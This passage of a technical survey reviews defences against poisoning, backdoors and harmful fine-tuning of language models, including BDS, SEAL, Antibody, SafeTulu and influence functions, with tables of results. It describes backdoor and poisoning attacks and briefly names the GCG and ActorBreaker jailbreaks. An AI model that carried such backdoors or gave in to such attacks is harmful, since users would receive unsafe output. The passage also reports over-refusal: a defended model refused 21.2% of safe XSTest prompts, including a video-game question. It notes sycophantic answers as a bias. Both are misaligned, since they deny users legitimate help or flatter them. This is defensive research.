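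Their own selection method does not use the loss. For each class, it keeps images that belong to the largest cluster in several layers of the network, then chooses those whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. It selected only clean images in 212 of 225 tests, and most of the exceptions were on SVHN. Like Meta-Sift, it assumes that most images in each class are clean.

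## Can the weights be inferred as probabilities?

A defender can treat the weights as unknowns and infer them from the data along with the model's parameters. Examples to which the model assigns low probability then get little weight. This works well against gross errors, but not against poison that the model can learn to fit. A 2025 defence for language models builds on this idea and almost eliminates harmful answers in tests, although much of its success seems to come from the safety examples it trains on.

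### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes an unknown quantity before any data arrives. The likelihood is the probability of the data for each possible value of the unknown. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, which describes the unknown after the data has arrived. For a model with parameters θ,

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) · Π p(xᵢ | θ)

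Ordinary training is closely related to probabilistic inference. If the loss ℓᵢ(θ) is −log p(xᵢ | θ), as it is for language models, the parameters with the lowest total loss also have the highest likelihood. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on 0.

### A weight on each likelihood

Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2017) raise each example's likelihood to an unknown power wᵢ and give the weights a prior of their own:

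p(θ, w | data) ∝ p(θ) · p(w) · Π p(xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

The logarithm of the last factor is −Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), so raising a likelihood to the power 0.1 is the same as giving the example a sample weight of 0.1. Without the prior p(w), the easiest way to increase the posterior would be to set the weight of every example with a positive loss to 0. The prior penalizes low weights, so a weight falls only if the reduction in weighted loss outweighs the penalty.

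The Gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers, gives a simple formula. Its density is proportional to w^(a−1) e^(−bw), so the terms of the log posterior that involve one weight are

(a − 1) log w − bw + w log p(x | θ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives (a − 1)/w − b + log p(x | θ) = 0, and therefore

w = (a − 1) / (b − log p(x | θ))

If a is greater than 1, less probable examples get smaller weights. With a = 2 and b = 1, a loss of 0 gives a weight of 1, a loss of 9 gives 0.1 and a loss of 99 gives 0.01. This weight depends only on how well the current model predicts the example, so it is not the probability that the example is clean, which the ideal importance weight measures.

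In the toy dataset of nine clean 10s and one poisoned 110, suppose the model is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and ignore a constant in its log likelihood. At the first guess of 20, each 10 has a loss of 50 and the 110 has a loss of 4,050. The formula gives them weights of about 0.02 and 0.00025, so the weighted mean is 10.14. Another round brings it to 10.002. But a search that started at 110 would settle at about 109.8, because from there the nine clean values look improbable. The posterior is much higher near 10, so the step-by-step search causes this error, not the model.

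### Three priors for the weights

Wang and colleagues compare the Gamma prior with two others. A Beta prior keeps every weight between 0 and 1, so no example counts for more than it would in the ordinary model. A scaled Dirichlet prior makes the n weights add up to n, so lowering some weights raises others. Its most probable weights follow the Gamma formula, with b chosen to make them add up to n.

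The table shows the most probable weights for three examples, with a = 2 for every prior and b = 1 for the Gamma and Beta priors.

| Prior | Loss 0.5 | Loss 0.7 | Loss 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Beta | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Scaled Dirichlet | 1.52 | 1.16 | 0.32 |

Wang and colleagues use the Gamma prior only for theory and advise against it in practice, because it lets weights rise or fall without limit. The Beta and Dirichlet priors performed similarly in their experiments. They prefer the Beta as the more cautious choice, but found the Dirichlet less sensitive to its settings. A Beta prior with both parameters below 1 favours weights near 0 or 1, so using it is similar to deciding whether to keep or delete each example.

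### The waiting-time example

In one simulation, a router measures how long it waits for each packet of data. Waiting times follow a Poisson distribution (a standard choice for counts) with a rate of 5 normally and 50 when the network fails. The model assumes a single rate, but 25 of the 100 readings come from failures.

The ordinary posterior centred on a rate of about 18, a little above the long-run average of 16.25 for such a mixture. It was narrow, even though that rate described neither kind of reading. The reweighted model estimated a rate of about 5 with little uncertainty, and the weights of the failure readings were almost zero. At a rate of 5, a reading of 50 has a log likelihood of about −73, compared with −1.7 for a reading of 5. Results were similar at failure rates up to 45%, and without failures the reweighted model did as well as the ordinary one.

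The method assumes that the majority is right. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on colour blindness, where family history matters far more for men than for women but the data doesn't record sex. With up to 40% women in the data, the reweighted model recovered the correct relationship for men and gave less weight to people who didn't fit it. The ordinary model described both groups badly. Reweighting is an improvement if men are the population of interest, but the women's data is also valid.

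The same thing happened when the team applied the method to real data, one million film ratings from about 6,000 users, with one weight per user. Replacing some users' films with random ones lowered those users' weights, and replacing more films lowered them further. With 2% of users corrupted, the average log likelihood on held-out data was −1.52 with the weights and −1.74 without. But in the original data, the method also gave low weights to some film enthusiasts who watched almost everything. One of them had seen 325 films, from *The Lion King* to *Hellraiser: Bloodline*.

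Weighted posteriors don't have to favour typical examples. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) points out that larger weights on under-represented examples can stop a common class from dominating the posterior. The rule that improbable data deserves less weight is the defender's assumption.

### Why very unlikely data loses its influence

Wang and colleagues also prove a result about extreme data. They use the influence function in its original statistical sense, which is the effect on an estimate of adding a tiny amount of data at a particular value. If the weight tends to 0 as the log likelihood goes to minus infinity, and the product of the weight and the log likelihood stays bounded, then a value's influence on the posterior mean tends to 0 as its likelihood under the true parameters tends to 0.

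The Gamma formula meets both conditions. In the bell-curve example with a = 2 and b = 1, a value at distance d from the guess pulls on it with a force of

d / (1 + d²/2)

The force is 0.67 at a distance of 1, 0.20 at 10 and 0.02 at 100. With the ordinary squared loss, it would be 1, 10 and 100 at the same distances. The force is strongest at a distance of about 1.4, so values that are only slightly off can do the most harm.

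### Poison that the model finds likely

The theorem gives no protection against a clean-label poison, which may be likely under the true parameters. It seems better suited to a backdoor with changed labels, because a clean model would find the attacker's label very unlikely. But the proof also requires the clean data to determine all the parameters, and with a backdoor, the clean data may not do so.

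In the two-parameter toy backdoor, clean images provide no information about b, which multiplies the trigger. With b = 0 and the content's multiplier a = 1, each poisoned image has a loss of 2, and the Gamma formula gives it a weight of 1/3. Training therefore still moves b towards −2, but more slowly. At b = −2, the poisoned images have a loss of 0 and a weight of 1, the same as clean images. If the prior is uniform over a and b, the backdoored model is more probable than the clean one, because it fits all the data.

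Setting a budget for how much data to discount does not solve this problem. *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data* (Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues, 2023) chooses the weights that make the data fit the model best while moving at most a share ε of the total weight. In the toy dataset with ε = 0.1, the method can reduce the 110's weight to 0 and spread it over the nine 10s, raising each to 1.11. But Dewaskar and colleagues caution that the data may identify only a set of possible models, all those within a distance ε of the data. For a flexible network, that set can include both the clean model and the backdoored one.

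### Adding trusted data

A trusted set can help choose between such models. *A Bayesian Approach to Data Point Selection* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) infers the weights and the model from a large, unreliable training set and a small trusted one. The trusted examples always have full weight. As the model learns the trusted examples, training examples that agree with them also tend to have low losses, and those examples gain weight.

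Inferring the weights as probabilities replaces bilevel optimisation. In a text-generation test, it took 61 seconds per 100 steps, about the same as ordinary training, compared with 113 for a bilevel method. Xu and colleagues report that its accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher than the bilevel method's when 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong. However, their trusted set contained 10,000 images, far more than many defenders would have.

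In early experiments, most of the weights shrank to 0 because lowering a weight always reduces the weighted loss, even for a good example. The team therefore added a prior that keeps the total weight close to a target that the defender has to choose.

### The Bayesian Data Scheduler

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to harmful fine-tuning. Its Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS) needs a trusted set of harmful requests paired with safe answers, but no examples of the attack. It is designed for a company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data and controls the training.

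A graphical model shows which quantities depend on which others. In BDS, each fine-tuning example has an unknown weight. The examples and their weights together determine the model θ, and the model determines the probability of the safe answers. Given θ, the safe answers tell the defender nothing more about the weights, so the safety data affects the weights only through the model. By Bayes' rule, the joint posterior is

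p(θ, w | D_ft, D_safe) ∝ p(D_safe | θ) · p(D_ft | θ, w) · p(D_ft | w)⁻¹ · p(θ, w)

D_ft is the customer's data and D_safe is the safety data. The first factor is high when the model gives the safe answers. The second is the weighted likelihood of the customer's data, exp(−Σ σ(wᵢ) ℓᵢ(θ)), where the function σ turns the raw number wᵢ into a training weight. The third corrects for how easily a model can fit the customer's data with those training weights, and the fourth is the prior.

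Apart from the prior, the change in a weight is proportional to

−[ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ̂)] · dσ/dwᵢ

Here θ̂ is a model that fits only the weighted customer data, so an example loses weight if its loss is higher under the model that also learns from the safety data. This comparison is sensible because an example doesn't lose weight just for being difficult. A difficult maths problem might have a loss of 3.0 under both models, a difference of 0, while a harmful answer might have a loss of 3.0 under the model that also learns from the safety data and 0.1 under θ̂.

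But Hu and colleagues then set the second loss to 0, reasoning that θ̂ would fit the customer's data almost perfectly. This avoids training a second model, but it leaves the raw loss as the only signal. Until the model learns to solve it, the maths problem looks as suspicious as the harmful answer.

### Sampling with noisy gradients

Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for a language model. BDS instead uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps:

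(θ, w) ← (θ, w) + (η/2) ∇ log p(θ, w | D_ft, D_safe) + √η · noise

The gradient moves the model and the weights towards more probable values, and the noise stops them from settling at one point. With small enough steps and a long enough run, the process visits each region about as often as its posterior probability warrants. In each round, BDS does the following:

1. Draw a batch of customer data and a batch of safety data.
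2. Update the model on the safety loss plus the weighted customer loss.
3. Update the weights using the new model's losses on the customer data.

*Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) criticises this kind of sampling as slow to converge, sensitive to the step size and noise level, and often unstable. It replaces the random noise with a group of candidate solutions that move towards probable regions while staying apart from one another.

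BDS makes little use of the distribution it is meant to sample. Like Xu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues keep only the last model instead of averaging over several samples, so uncertainty about the weights does not affect the final answers. They also use a flat prior for the weights that treats all real values alike. Combined with the bounded weights described below, this prior gives a posterior whose total probability is infinite, so the process has no proper distribution over the weights to converge to. In practice, BDS is a noisy form of training with weights that depend on the loss.

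### Why softmax weights can rise as well as fall

If σ leaves wᵢ unchanged, the gradient for each weight is −ℓᵢ, so all the weights fall. A sigmoid slows the fall but doesn't change its direction. BDS uses a softmax over all the customer's examples, so the training weights always add up to 1. The gradient becomes

−σᵢ · (ℓᵢ − Σ σₖ ℓₖ)

The sum is the weighted average loss. An example's weight rises if its loss is below this average and falls if its loss is above it.

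Suppose three examples have losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 3.0. With equal weights of 1/3, the average loss is 1.4, and the first gradient is (1.4 − 0.5)/3 = 0.30.

| Function | Loss 0.5 | Loss 0.7 | Loss 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.50 | −0.70 | −3.00 |
| Sigmoid, starting at w = 0 | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.75 |
| Softmax | +0.30 | +0.23 | −0.53 |

The softmax gradients add up to 0, so the scheduler only moves weight from some examples to others. This prevents the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw, without needing a target for the total weight. It also means BDS cannot reject a whole dataset. If the three losses were 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 because all three examples were harmful, the first would still gain weight.

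### Results on language models

In the main tests, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment classification task, after replacing some of them with harmful ones. BDS had 1,000 safety examples. To compute the harmful score, the team gave the fine-tuned model 1,000 harmful test requests and measured the percentage of its answers that a moderation model classed as unsafe. The strongest competitor was Booster, a defence that trains the model to withstand simulated harmful updates before the customer's data arrives.

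| Harmful share of the data | Booster | BDS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 25.5 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 40.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 77.2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 76.6 | 1.8 |

Across five shares of harmful data from 0% to 20%, the average score was 1.34 with BDS, 10.94 with Booster and 33.58 for a model whose only defence was safety training before fine-tuning. Average task accuracy was 93.8% with BDS and 93.0% with Booster.

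At a harmful share of 10%, BDS scored 1.3 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.9 on Qwen2-7B, compared with 11.2 and 1.6 for Booster. Across four fine-tuning tasks on Llama 2, including school maths and open-ended instructions, BDS scored between 1.1 and 2.3. All three models are small and now old. With only 100 safety examples, BDS scored 1.7, while Booster's score rose to 62.2. BDS also stayed effective when the harmful and safety examples came from different collections, scoring between 0.8 and 1.9.

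Hu and colleagues also compared BDS with DSIR, which resamples the customer's data to resemble the safety data, much as importance weights would. DSIR scored 56.1, worse than the undefended model's 33.7. One likely reason is that the safety data consists of harmful requests with safe answers. The customer's harmful examples also contain such requests, so they may resemble the safety data more than film reviews do.

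In another version of BDS, a network with 125 million parameters reads each example and calculates its weight, so it can weight new data without further training. This version scored 1.7 on the sentiment task. Applying the trained network to new examples of that task gave a score of 2.5, and applying it to a news classification task gave 2.8. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because the harmful examples came from the same collection in both tasks and only the benign examples were of a new kind.

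### How much of the protection comes from the weights?

When 100% of the training data was harmful, the result cannot have come from moving weight to benign examples, because there were none. The softmax weights still added up to 1, so all the weight was on harmful data. The model stayed safe because it was learning safe answers at the same time. For this test, Hu and colleagues increased the number of safety examples from 1,000 to 5,000, which they say made the defence more stable.

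Other tests removed one part of the method at a time. These are the results with 30% harmful data, with Booster for comparison:

| Training | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BDS without safety examples | 78.1 | 93.8% |
| Booster | 40.6 | 92.1% |
| Safety examples mixed in, no weights | 11.2 | 93.7% |
| Full BDS | 1.2 | 93.3% |

Without safety examples, the weights provided no visible protection. Nothing then trained the model to give harmful answers a low probability, so their losses were no longer high. Mixing in the safety examples without weights did much better than Booster and accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between Booster and BDS. Adding the weights removed most of the remaining harm.

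The scheduler's choice of examples may not explain even this last step. In the published equations, the customer's 1,000 examples share a total weight of 1, while each of the 1,000 safety examples has a weight of 1. If the experiments followed the equations literally, adding the softmax also made the customer's data count far less overall. A useful control would give every customer example the same fixed weight of 1/1,000, but the paper reports no such test. Plots of the final weights do provide some direct evidence that the scheduler chooses well. At harmful shares from 20% to 90%, most benign examples have higher weights than nearly all the harmful ones.

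Some of the other results are hard to explain. With 10% harmful data, bell-shaped priors on the weights gave harmful scores between 20.1 and 21.8, compared with 1.2 for the flat prior. Hu and colleagues suggest that these priors imposed the wrong constraints, but the widest had a standard deviation of 10, which should hardly have constrained the weights. Sigmoid weights scored 16.7, worse than mixing without weights did with three times as much harmful data. Changing the starting value of the weights made almost no difference, with scores between 1.1 and 1.5, but this doesn't show that the method is robust, because adding the same number to every wᵢ leaves a softmax unchanged.

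A model can also get a low harmful score by refusing too much. On XSTest, a set of prompts designed to detect this, the model trained with BDS fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts. For example, it declined to explain how to poison a character in the video game *The Witcher 3*. Hu and colleagues attribute these refusals to the base model's limited language ability, but they did not run the same test on the other defences, so it is unknown how much the safety examples contributed.

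## What has been achieved on language models?

Developers have used impact scores and learned weights to preserve language models' refusals during fine-tuning and to find mistakes in data about human preferences. Methods that combine weights with plenty of safety data have achieved the lowest rates of harmful answers. The largest test, on almost a million examples, deleted suspicious data instead of reweighting it and produced modest gains. The defended models had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

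### Why text is harder to score

Developers often shrink a language model's gradients with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it, but the gradients are still large. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used LoRA on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each example's gradient had 42 million numbers and took up 160 MB, or 16 TB for 100,000 examples. They shuffled each gradient's numbers, multiplied them by random factors and added them up in equal-sized bins, which left 256 KB per example, or about 26 GB for all 100,000.

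A language model also makes a separate prediction for each token in a text. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) show in *Antibody* that the effect of a training step on a test answer is approximately a sum over all pairs of training and test tokens. A training answer of 200 tokens and a test answer of 100 have 20,000 such pairs, so a few harmful words in a long, ordinary text can barely change the total. Some methods save time by using only the start of each answer, but they can miss harm that comes later.

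Text that damages a language model may look harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He, Xia and Henderson picked 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the chosen texts were lists or maths questions, which a filter for harmful content would not normally remove.

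### SEAL: learning which examples to keep

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies bilevel optimisation to a customer's fine-tuning data, with safe answers as the trusted set. It learns a number for each of the customer's examples and uses a softmax to turn these numbers into weights.

SEAL avoids a full training run for every set of weights by training one model on both datasets at once, gradually moving the emphasis from the trusted data to the customer's. In the full version, a second model trains only on the customer's data. An example whose loss is higher under the first model than under the second probably conflicts with the trusted data, so SEAL lowers its weight. The experiments used a version that needs less compute. Like the Bayesian Data Scheduler, it treats the second model's loss as zero, so it can also lower the weight of examples that are difficult but harmless.

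SEAL learns weights for the training examples but uses them only to rank the data. In the main tests, the defender kept the top 80%, deleted the rest, and fine-tuned on the remaining examples with equal weights.

The fine-tuning data consisted of 90,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations. The trusted set was another 112,000 examples from the same collection as the ordinary ones. This set-up favours SEAL because the share of data it kept almost exactly matched the share that was ordinary, and because the selector could have done well by recognising the collection's style without learning anything about safety. Few defenders will have a trusted set as large as the dataset they want to clean.

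GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data. A win rate of 50% means that the two did equally well. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful requests | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 56.3% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| DSIR (resampling to resemble the trusted set) | 54.0% | 57.6% | 55.8% |
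| All data plus a few safety examples | 64.5% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| SEAL | 69.3% | 60.2% | 53.9% |
| SEAL plus a few safety examples | 77.3% | 67.2% | 53.9% |

Adding safety examples, which made up only 2–3% of the fine-tuning data, improved responses to harmful requests more than random selection or DSIR did. On a second model, Merlinite-7B, it did slightly better than SEAL on harmful requests, with a win rate of 62.9% against 61.5%. The win rate measures which of two answers GPT-4 preferred, not how often a model complies with a harmful request.

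On Merlinite, SEAL did no better than random selection when the defender kept only 20% of the data. The average win rate on the two safety tests rose by 15.2 percentage points with a random 20% and by 14.2 to 14.5 points with the 20% that SEAL ranked highest. Fine-tuning on the random 20% took 3 hours, and training the selector added at least another 14. Much of the safety gain at this level apparently came from fine-tuning less. SEAL's ranking was useful when the defender kept 80% of the data, raising the win rate by 15.7 to 19.1 points, compared with 5.0 for random selection.

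Shen and colleagues also used SEAL to select 90% of a dataset with no unsafe examples. The average win rate over all three tests rose by 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for random selection. This is weak evidence that SEAL can find ordinary data that damages safety.

### Antibody: new weights for every batch

Antibody does use its weights in training. For each example in a batch, it asks whether the model finds the customer's answer more likely than a refusal. If x is the request, y the customer's answer and y_r a stock refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request", the score is

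r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π(y_r | x) ]

where π is the probability the model gives to an answer. A softmax over the B examples in the batch turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The constant τ controls how much the weights differ, and Nguyen and colleagues set it to 1. If a batch contains an easy maths problem with a score of 3, a harder one with a score of 2, and a harmful example with a score of −1, their weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The harmful example has almost no effect, but the harder problem also counts for much less than the easy one.

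Comparing the probability of the answer with that of a refusal is more sensible than using the answer's raw loss. A model may give a low probability to a difficult maths solution, but it should also give a low probability to refusing a maths question. The comparison relies on the model already refusing when it should.

A weakness of the formula as written is that it tends to give longer answers less weight, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If two harmless answers have 20 and 120 tokens, every token has a probability of 0.9, and the refusals are equally unlikely, the shorter answer gets about 38,000 times as much weight. The paper's analysis assumes that all answers have similar lengths, which is more reasonable for sentiment labels than for open-ended instructions.

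Before the customer's data arrives, Antibody safety-trains the model on 4,972 harmful requests, each paired with both a refusal and a compliant answer. This training teaches the model to refuse and moves it to a region where the loss on the compliant answers is nearly flat, so that harmful examples produce small gradients. It also simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to keep refusing afterwards, which helps keep the sample weights reliable.

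Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 school maths problems, replacing up to a quarter of them with harmful requests and compliant answers. The table gives the harmful scores, including those for Booster and Lisa, a defence that alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety examples.

| Harmful share | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
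| 0% | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 10.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 19.1 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 27.9 | 8.2 | 13.5 | 1.3 |

Average accuracy on the maths problems was 15.1% with Antibody, 16.2% with Booster and 11.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. When 20% of the training data was harmful, Antibody's harmful score was 0.6 on Qwen-2-7B and 0.9 on Gemma-2-9B.

It did much worse on open-ended instructions, where Llama 2's harmful score was 24.2, compared with 11.4 for Lisa. That test was a single run with 100 passes through the data instead of 20, so the task itself may not explain the worse result. On a sentiment task, Gemma's harmful score was 11.3.

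The weights account for part of the success. With a harmful share of 20%, the harmful score was 23.9 after ordinary training and 13.0 after training for a flat loss. Adding the weights cut it by about two-thirds, to 4.4, but also lowered maths accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%. Adding the simulated attack as well cut the harmful score to 1.2. The published tests add the weights only after training for a flat loss, so they don't show how well the weights would work on a model with ordinary safety training.

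The average harmful score over three tasks was 6.4 when the safety training used only 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 1.3 when it used the full set. The attack examples differed from the safety examples but came from the same family of datasets. In a test with harmful examples from other sources, their scores stayed mostly below those of the benign data, but Nguyen and colleagues report only these scores, not how the fine-tuned model behaved.

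Antibody's safety training took 5.8 hours instead of 1.0, and each fine-tuning job took 28 minutes instead of 16. Antibody also became less effective at high learning rates. The tests didn't include a backdoor. A harmless request with a trigger and a subtly wrong answer would probably get a normal weight, because the model has no reason to refuse it.

### SimpleLoRIF: scoring a million examples

Reddy and colleagues wanted a score that takes little enough compute to use on a whole fine-tuning dataset. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, uses LoRIF's compressed gradients but leaves out the curvature. It also computes gradients only in the last four of the model's transformer blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up the network. Gradient calculations run backwards from the output, so the program can stop after those four. Eight H100 graphics processors scored 939,343 examples in 61 minutes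 with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters.

They first tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. For example, models trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice. They collected harmful answers that two such models gave to non-coding questions and used these answers as the query. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar their gradients were to the query's.

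| Model used for scoring | AUC before insecure-code training | AUC after it | AUC after it, using the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The result for Mistral shows that gradients can link harmful answers to training data that has no obvious relation to them. For Qwen, an insecure example outranks a secure one only about 60% of the time. When Qwen scored the data using Mistral's answers, the ranking reversed, so a defender would have removed mostly secure code.

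The AUCs measured before insecure-code training matter most for prevention, because a defender wants to find bad data before it does damage. At that stage, the scores were close to chance or slightly misleading. For this kind of harm, the method looks more useful for tracing the cause afterwards.

### SafeTulu: deleting a fifth of a dataset

The second test concerned a more general loss of safety. Reddy and colleagues scored Tulu 3, a popular public fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 unsafe answers from another collection. They deleted the 20% of examples (about 188,000) whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers, and named the remaining dataset SafeTulu. This filter gives each example a weight of 0 or 1. They suggest the scores could also be used to give safe data more weight, but did not test this.

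They then fine-tuned four models on the full dataset and on several filtered versions, with three random seeds each. For comparison, one filter used a language model to judge which examples looked unsafe, and another used the earlier gradient method of He, Xia and Henderson. The table shows how often the GCG jailbreak succeeded. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

| Model | Full dataset | Random 20% removed | Language-model judge | Earlier gradient method | SafeTulu |
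|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The headline claim that SafeTulu reduces jailbreak success by up to 22% covers only the three small models. The 22% is the relative reduction on Qwen, where the success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the relative reduction was about 40%, but the success rate was already low and fell by only 4.7 points.

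SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns, though the gains were only 3 to 7 points. Scores on knowledge, maths, coding and medical tests stayed close to those for the full dataset. The rate of needless refusals changed little and fell slightly on three of the four models, so the models did not simply refuse more.

Removing more data helped only up to a point. On the small Llama, GCG's success rate fell from 38.0% to 33.7% when the filter removed 10% of the data and to 30.3% at 20%, but rose to 39.0% at 40%. Reddy and colleagues think a filter eventually starts removing examples that support safety. Some of this may happen even at 20%, because the filter removed about 40% of two subsets intended for safety training, and one published example of removed data is a plain refusal of an illegal request.

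Among the other removed examples, Python error messages and simple "write a function" tasks were unusually common, possibly because short, direct answers teach a model to comply at once. But removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the 11 main subsets, and nobody has tested whether removing just these types of data improves safety.

The team planted no poison in Tulu 3, so the experiment measures protection against accidental harm. A deliberate attack would be a harder test. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found in their experiments, the filter would have to place nearly all of them in the top fifth, using a query that may be unrelated to the backdoor. Reddy and colleagues suggest combining SimpleLoRIF with methods designed to detect poison. They also propose that AI labs could use it to screen new fine-tuning data before adding the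 data to a larger mixture.

### Biased and mistaken preferences

Many language models learn from human preferences as well as from example answers. A labeller sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model's loss on one choice is

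ℓ = −log S(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If someone swaps the two labels, it is 2.13. An attacker can therefore poison the data without writing any text, just by making bad choices.

Min and colleagues imitated two common biases in a set of 15,000 choices. They changed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They then used influence functions to estimate which choices raised the reward model's loss on a validation set. The preferred answers in that set were helpful and short for the length bias, and helpful and objective for sycophancy.

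Influence functions detected the changed labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length bias and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on outliers or the reward model's uncertainty. At the same rate of false alarms, they also found more of the changed labels than GPT-4o did, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy. A validation set of 50 examples was enough, but it had to resemble the training data. When it came from a different dataset, the AUC was only 0.62. Each validation set targeted one bias, so the defender also had to know which bias to look for.

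The method also found labelling errors in the original, unaltered dataset. People checked the 100 choices that looked most harmful and judged 47 to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with 13 mislabelled among 100 random choices. Deleting all 100 suspicious choices would therefore have discarded a fair amount of good data. A mistaken preference can instead be corrected by swapping the labels. When the team did this for the most suspicious choices and retrained the model, accuracy rose on the two validation sets, but the team had used the same sets to select which labels to swap.

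Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested whether removing suspicious preference labels improves a reward model. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 validation pairs. Removing the 10% of examples with the worst influence scores raised test accuracy by 1.5%. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

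They also compared influence functions with plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature. Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful examples. Removing the 30% it rated most helpful lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions rated most helpful left it at about 56%. But removing the examples that gradient similarity rated most harmful worked about as well as removing examples at random.

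Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that harmful examples lie where the loss curves steeply, so the curvature contains important information about them. But in their results, the two methods largely agreed about which examples were worst and disagreed about which were best, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. SafeTulu also shows that a score without curvature can find at least some harmful data. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's experiment covers one small dataset, and the reward model's input omitted the posts that the summaries described, so it doesn't settle whether a defender needs the curvature.

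### Repairing a poisoned summariser

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, used influence functions against deliberate poisoning of summarisation models. The poisoned summaries reversed the sentiment of the original, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a social bias. The attacks used no trigger, so the poisoned models misbehaved on ordinary documents. Clean documents are therefore suitable queries here, though they would not be for most backdoors.

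The defence has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data, then calculate each example's influence on the loss over 1,000 clean validation documents. Keep the 20% with the largest influence, whether positive or negative, as candidates.
2. Check the candidates with tools for each type of attack, such as a sentiment classifier and a test of whether the summary agrees with the document. Flag any example that fails a check.
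3. Train the model briefly to raise its loss on the flagged examples, for at most 50 small steps. Stop early if the quality of its summaries falls too far.

The last step is a form of unlearning that in effect gives the flagged examples a negative weight after training, much as Anti-Backdoor Learning does for images.

The experiments covered nine models and six datasets. With 10% of the data poisoned, the 20% of training examples with the largest influence contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and attack. The paper reports a recall of 84% to 94% after the checks, but this must count only the poison already among the candidates, because the checks cannot recover examples that the first step missed. For sentiment attacks on BART, an older summarisation model, the first step kept 86% of the poison and the checks found 93% of that, so the overall recall was about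 80%. For social bias in Vicuna-13B, the overall recall was about 60%.

The next table compares the defence with other ways of repairing the model. The recovery rate, averaged over all models, datasets and attacks, measures how much of the poisoned behaviour disappeared.

| Method | Recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the flagged examples and retrain | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Influence functions and unlearning | 85.3% | 14 minutes |
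| Retrain only the affected parts of a divided dataset (SISA) | 76.1% | 22 minutes |
| Remove the neurons most active on the poison | 70.0% | 8 minutes |
| TracIn and unlearning | 68.0% | 35 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 59.0% | 25 minutes |

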